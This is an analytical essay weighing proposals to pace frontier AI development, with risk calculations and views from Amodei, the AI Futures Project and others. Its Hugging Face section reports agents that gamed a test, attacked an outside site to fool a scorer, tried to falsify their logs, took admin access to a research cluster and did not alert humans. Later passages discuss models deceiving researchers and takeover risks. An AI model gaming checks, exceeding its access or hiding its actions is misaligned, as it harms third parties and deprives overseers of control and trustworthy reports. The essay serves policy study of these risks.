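The risk of misuse depends on who can get a capable model and how well everyone else can defend themselves. A slowdown would delay new dangerous abilities and give hospitals and banks more time to secure their systems, but it would not stop criminals from using models they have already downloaded.

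Economic disruption depends more on how quickly businesses adopt AI than on how quickly developers improve it. A research cap that moved compute to customers could speed up job losses at first, because employers would have more capacity to replace workers with existing models. The delays under discussion are also short compared with the time people need to change careers. The 60- to 90-day wait that Amodei proposes would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by an estimated 3.5 to 5 months, while a university degree takes years.

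A slowdown could increase or reduce the concentration of power, depending on which companies have to slow down. Any government that enforces a limit also gains some power over the companies.

The AI Futures Project has proposed a much longer delay, which would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks this would reduce loss of control, job loss and concentrated power, and give governments time to make policy. The claim is convincing for job loss, since a decade is long enough for people to retrain, but less so for concentrated power, because a few companies could stay ahead for the whole decade.

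A slowdown also makes the dangerous period longer, so it does not automatically lower the total risk. Let *r* be the chance of a disaster in any one month and *T* the number of months that developers spend in the dangerous range of capabilities. The chance of at least one disaster is

P = 1 − (1 − r)ᵀ

Halving the speed of progress doubles the time it takes to reach a given level of capability, so the total risk falls only if the risk per month falls by more than half. If the danger comes entirely from new abilities as they appear, the monthly risk falls by only half, because new abilities appear half as often, and the total stays about the same. The case for slowing down therefore depends on what people do with the extra months.

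### The Hugging Face incident

Amodei's second reason for pacing was the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, work at the company for a total of six days to investigate the incident for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

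Investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged some 70,000 messages on a message board they had improvised, and that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The agents were taking a hacking test and had already found a way to produce answers without solving the problems. They expected an automated scorer to check how they got their answers, and most attacked Hugging Face to learn how to fool it. The scorer made no such check, according to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*. Some agents also tried to falsify the records of what they had done, mostly without success. Between three and six briefly considered alerting a human, but none did.

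OpenAI's monitoring did not catch the attack in time. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as an ordinary customer, worried about its own data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its agents were responsible until 20 July.

METR's investigation covered events only up to 13 July, but OpenAI says that agents gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters between 13 and 19 July. The investigators relied partly on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, although it was one of the models involved in the attack. They saw no sign that it lied, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed.

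Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote afterwards that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Cotra expects that within six months agents will be able to set up a rogue deployment, meaning copies of a model that keep running inside a company without its knowledge. A reader commenting on *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* stressed that this does not mean a takeover itself is six months away. The 50% is an impression, since nobody has a scale for measuring distance to a takeover. But the agents showed several things a takeover would need, such as cooperation in large numbers, concealment and persistence over days.

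The incident supports pacing because more capable models with the same faults could do much more damage, and capabilities are improving quickly. But much of what went wrong was a failure of ordinary security. OpenAI had not isolated the test environment well enough, and it admitted that early signals could have led to a faster response. It has since tightened isolation and monitoring without a general slowdown. A limit on releases also would not have covered the unreleased internal prototype that led the attack.

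Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education technology, commented that it was not clear the measures proposed in Amodei's essay addressed the risk it described. Embedded evaluators might have noticed the message board, which OpenAI's own systems did not flag, but they would help only if they were watching the right tests at the right time.

### What researchers and governments could do with more time

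Amodei compares research on the models of 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, whereas today's models give researchers real failures to work on. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, said after METR's report that no laboratory had a robust solution to these problems, and that Perez and many colleagues wanted time to solve them before the industry built much more capable systems. Platformer also cites a study by the UK's AI Security Institute in which every model tested tried to cheat at least sometimes, so the problem is unlikely to be specific to one company.

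Extra time could also prevent particular failures. If developers had to wait nine months before using a new model for research, as Lifland and colleagues suggested, models would take longer to become capable of sabotaging that research or of training their successors to share their goals. A common limit on risk could make precautions more practical. Suppose a safer training method is ten times less efficient. A company that adopted it alone would fall behind, but if every company had to stay below the limit, all of them would have a reason to use it.

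Governments and other institutions also need time to adapt. After the breach, Sam Altman said on a podcast that developers might have to pace AI "to give ourselves enough time for society to harden" around new capabilities (quoted in Axios). The July statement likewise said that companies and governments might need the "option to buy time" to improve security and supervision and deal with new dangers (quoted in Reece, 2026). Amodei adds that the public needs time to debate how society should use AI.

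It is less certain that institutions would use the time. Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that the public hates preparing for threats but loves reacting to them afterwards. If so, legislators might spend an extra year on other matters if nothing went wrong. Safety researchers would be less likely to waste it, since reducing these risks is already their job, but they would need compute and access to the models. A cap on capabilities research would not provide either by itself, though the rule could also reserve some of the freed compute for safety.

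### The AI Futures Project's 75% and 40% example

Lifland and colleagues illustrated the benefit of limiting risk with numbers given "for the sake of example". In their scenario, developers working at full speed take a year and a half to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top human experts at virtually every intellectual task. Assessors put the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75% if nobody slows down. With limits on risk, the chance falls to about 40% while the United States stays ahead of China.

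The group worked out that with three frontier companies, a 40% total allows each company a risk of roughly 1% a month. Three companies over 18 months make 54 company-months, so

1 − 0.99⁵⁴ ≈ 42%

By the same arithmetic, the total risk of 75% at full speed is about 2.5% per company per month. Limits on risk would probably also lengthen the period. If it grew from 18 months to 30, a total of 40% would allow only about 0.57% per company per month, so each company would have to cut its monthly risk by more than three-quarters. Slowing down does not achieve that by itself, and the example assumes that the extra safety work succeeds.

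The 1% monthly limit is very loose by the standards of other industries. Lifland and colleagues compare it with the US Federal Aviation Administration's limit of one catastrophic failure condition in a billion flight hours. A 1% risk per month is about 1 in 73,000 per hour, which is nearly 14,000 times the aviation limit, and the outcome would be much worse. They also warn that even 1% might be hard to achieve, because a company would need plans for a training run that produced a more capable model than expected, and for a model caught trying to access its data centre without supervision.

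The example illustrates how the factors combine and is not evidence that the risk is 75%. Aviation regulators can count crashes, but there are no AI takeovers to count, so assessors would have to estimate the risk from tests and incidents. Reasonable estimates could differ by a factor of ten or more.

### Whether an American slowdown is enough

Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree about how much time safety requires. In his November essay, Amodei argued that the risk from building AI depends on how carefully companies train models, how well they can see what is happening inside a model, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and wrote that "with the right choices" people can make the risks very small. Amodei also wants cooperation with China, but says little about it in that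 essay.

Lifland read Amodei as implying that a slowdown within the United States would probably be enough, though Amodei does not say so. Lifland's group thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. It doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI's help. The group would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States was serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, the group would have American companies resume research as slowly as they could without losing.

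*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) helps explain the disagreement by estimating how much time for safety work different levels of political will would allow. Strong international cooperation might provide ten years. The US government alone could secure one to three years, and a leading company acting alone could use only its own lead of two to nine months. Amodei's hope of "an extra year or two" fits the second case, while Lifland's many years require the first. Greenblatt, who later took part in METR's investigation, expected the company-only plan to be hasty and possibly makeshift.

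Even an international agreement would leave a large risk, according to some of its supporters. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% if the group's international plan goes ahead, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The group puts the chance of such a plan happening at only 5% to 20%. If the alternative were the 40% case from the August example, a one-in-ten chance of an agreement would lower the overall risk to

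0.1 × 15% + 0.9 × 40% = 37.5%

An even chance of an agreement would lower the risk of disaster to 27.5%. This calculation combines a forecast with an illustrative figure, and the two define disaster slightly differently, so only the pattern is useful. On these numbers, an American slowdown would be worth more if it made an agreement much more likely, and less if it used up the lead the United States could bargain with.

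Mowshowitz thinks careful work solves most of the problems with today's systems, but he doubts Amodei's premise that it will also be enough for much stronger ones, which he says Amodei asserts without much argument. Amodei responds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This is a weaker assurance than a published threshold would be, because outsiders cannot check what evidence would change the company's mind.

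### If China does not slow down

Many opponents of pacing fear that authoritarian governments would gain from it. Anthropic described such an outcome in a scenario for 2028, in which Chinese firms exploit loopholes in American chip controls, catch up with American firms and perhaps overtake them. Authoritarian governments then shape the rules for AI and use the best models for large-scale repression. The mistake in this scenario is failing to tighten controls on compute. The United States could tighten those controls while slowing its own companies, which is roughly what Amodei proposes.

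Lifland and colleagues also argue that China might slow down too, because its government wants AI to be safe. If it did not, they suggest, the United States could still slow down, using up part of its lead, and speed up again when Chinese dominance became imminent. The weakness of this plan is that officials would have to recognise that point early enough, even though companies in both countries can keep their best models private.

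The risk of theft weakens the objection further. The group says American companies are far from able to protect their models against a determined government. If they raced to superhuman AI with poor security, China might steal it almost at once, erasing the lead that racing was supposed to protect. Companies that slowed down while rapidly improving their security might therefore end up further ahead when it mattered most. Nobody has tested this, and it depends on companies spending the time on security, as Anthropic says it is doing during its delayed training run.

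### If careful developers give up their lead

A slowdown by one company could put a less careful company in front. Downes quotes Anthropic as saying that a unilateral pause "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider public discussion that was missing. This is a good argument against one company slowing alone, but it doesn't apply to a rule that covers every company.

Amodei also thinks it matters who leads because a leading company can interest other companies in responsible practices, an idea he calls the Race to the Top. He says Anthropic adopts such a practice and attracts people who care about it. When one of them turns down another company's offer, Amodei asks the recruit to tell that company why, and he says the other companies then become much more interested in the practice. He admits that this works better for a company in the lead, and that being ahead also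 speeds up the whole field.

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's lead makes rivals both copy its safety practices and race towards superintelligence, and that the second effect is more serious. Amodei says the Race to the Top still works to some extent from behind, so Anthropic would lose only some of its influence by slowing down. The objection to slowing down also assumes that outsiders know which developer is safest. Amodei says similar, though less severe, incidents have happened at Anthropic too.

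Even Karpf, who thinks Amodei's proposals serve Anthropic, agrees with Amodei that a few loosely regulated companies racing for customers and investors are likely to produce the worst outcomes. They disagree about who should make the rules, but that disagreement would matter much less if a public body made them.

### Whether safety research needs stronger models

If researchers learn most from strong models, stopping now might leave them studying the wrong thing. In 2023, Amodei raised this objection to slowing down. Another version of the objection is that AI will soon be able to do much of the alignment research itself, so the best time to slow down is when it can.

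Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* recalls that some people argued in 2023 for saving a pause until near the end, when AI would be good enough to help and even six months would be valuable. Scott Alexander thinks we have reached that point. Waiting another year would always mean better AI, so that reason alone can't determine when to stop waiting. Governments would also need a long time to coordinate a slowdown, so they have to start before the ideal moment.

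Relying on AI to do safety research carries a further risk, because a model that deceives its users might also deceive the researchers who use it. METR had this worry about GPT-5.6 Sol. Stronger models would be more useful as research assistants, but their errors would be harder to catch. Researchers therefore need some time with models they can still check before they depend on models too strong to check.

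### The cost of delayed benefits

Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, a delay would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented.

A rough calculation shows how the two sides can reach opposite conclusions. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose advanced AI could eventually prevent half of those deaths, and a one-year slowdown postponed this by a full year. The delay would cost 30 million lives. If an AI takeover would kill all eight billion people alive, each percentage point of takeover risk is equivalent to 80 million expected deaths. The slowdown would then save lives overall if it reduced the risk by more than

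30 ÷ 80 ≈ 0.4 percentage points

Someone who accepts the example in which the risk falls from 75% to 40% would readily support the delay, but someone who puts the total risk at 0.1% would oppose it, because it could not reduce the risk by the 0.4 percentage points needed to justify it. The calculation leaves out future generations, which would favour caution, and takeovers that people survive, which would count for less than 80 million deaths per percentage point.

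It probably also overstates the loss from delay. A research cap would leave existing models available, with more compute to run them, and scientists could continue to use them against disease. Kokotajlo thinks that even if AI never improved again, today's systems would produce a transformation comparable to the internet over 20 years. The loss would therefore be whatever new models could achieve beyond better use of existing ones. That loss could still be large in medicine if the hardest problems need abilities that no model has yet.

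### Spreading capability or containing it

If a slowdown let followers catch up, more companies would have frontier models. Each would have less power over customers and the public, but something could go wrong at more companies.

If *n* developers each have an independent chance *r* of causing a serious accident in a year, the chance of at least one accident is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If each developer independently has a 1% chance of causing a serious accident, the chance that at least one does is about 3% with three developers and 18% with 20. For 20 developers to be as safe as three, each would have to reduce its chance to about 0.15%. Overseers can also watch a few companies more closely than many. METR needed people on site to understand one incident at one company, and the OECD counted 47 developers of language models in April 2026.

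The formula assumes that each developer's risk stays the same as others join. Konwinski disputes this, arguing that "Safety is error correction" and that medicine, aviation and engineering became safer because many people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes. If the best scientists can reach the frontier only by joining a few secretive companies, fewer people will find the flaws. The comparison is useful for understanding failures, since airlines share accident reports, but aviation also relies on strict licensing, which bars anyone from flying a passenger jet without approval.

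Critics of concentration also consider it a danger in itself. In Asia Times in June, Derek Levine argued that the most serious risk was a few companies and states controlling information, with AI systems giving each person a slightly different picture of reality. Levine favoured more competition and transparency instead of a slowdown, and thought that loss of control was not imminent, a judgement that looked more doubtful after the events of July. But a slowdown would not remove the danger Levine describes, and a safety rule that protected a few companies could make it worse.

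The two aims conflict most directly over open-weight models. More than a hundred companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Meta, signed a letter in July supporting these models. Alexander is neutral about a ban and doubts that open weights are the urgent danger. Alexander thinks publishing weights is the only way an AI can really belong to its user, and that without it people may end up as "corporate serfs" of the companies whose models they rely on. Nobody knows how to align any advanced AI, so the large companies do not have a safe system that hobbyists could ruin. If the companies did solve alignment, their lead of about six months over open-weight models would give them time to warn of the danger and prepare defences.

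Alexander adds that misuse tends to come with warnings. Criminals will cause some expensive hacks before they can cause a collapse, and governments will act after the first of these. An AI planning a takeover would try to give no warning, so Alexander thinks safety campaigners should save their political influence for preventing one. Alexander admits that bioterrorism may come without warning too, because attempts are so rare that AI could become very dangerous before anyone tried.

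A slowdown would change some of the conditions this argument depends on. There are six months of warning because closed models are ahead of open-weight ones. A slowdown that applied only to the leading companies would shrink that lead, and the lead would disappear if a follower caught up. In that case, a rule meant to weaken the leaders would also remove one of the main reasons for thinking that open-weight models are not an urgent concern.

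After the first disaster, a government could stop new releases, but it could not withdraw models already published. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that copies spread quickly, and that Hugging Face hosts thousands of versions of advanced models with their safeguards deliberately removed. Developers have no shared standard for deciding whether to publish a model, so each decides for itself.

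Governments may also react more slowly than Alexander expects. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, the researcher Stephen Casper cites the Internet Watch Foundation's finding that people who make sexual images of children prefer open models because they can run them on their own devices, where nobody can moderate the results. This harm to individuals has continued for years without leading to a general ban, though a large attack on companies or infrastructure might provoke a stronger response.

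Some measures would let more people inspect frontier models without giving everyone a copy. Konwinski proposes a research commons, a public-interest institution with frontier-scale compute and access to the best models, while accepting that it could not match the largest companies' budgets. Embedding evaluators in the companies would let a smaller group see their internal work. Both measures would help find faults without adding a commercial competitor or releasing weights that criminals could download. They would do little to reduce the companies' power, since the companies would still decide what to build and sell unless the law let inspectors stop them.

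Anthropic supports open-weight models "that don't have dangerous capabilities". This would let weaker models spread while containing the most dangerous ones, so much depends on which capabilities a government treats as dangerous. In September, by Anthropic's own assessment, GLM-5.3 could already match Mythos Preview at building complete cyberattacks. Developers elsewhere can keep running and modifying GLM-5.3 even if a slowdown delays the next models.
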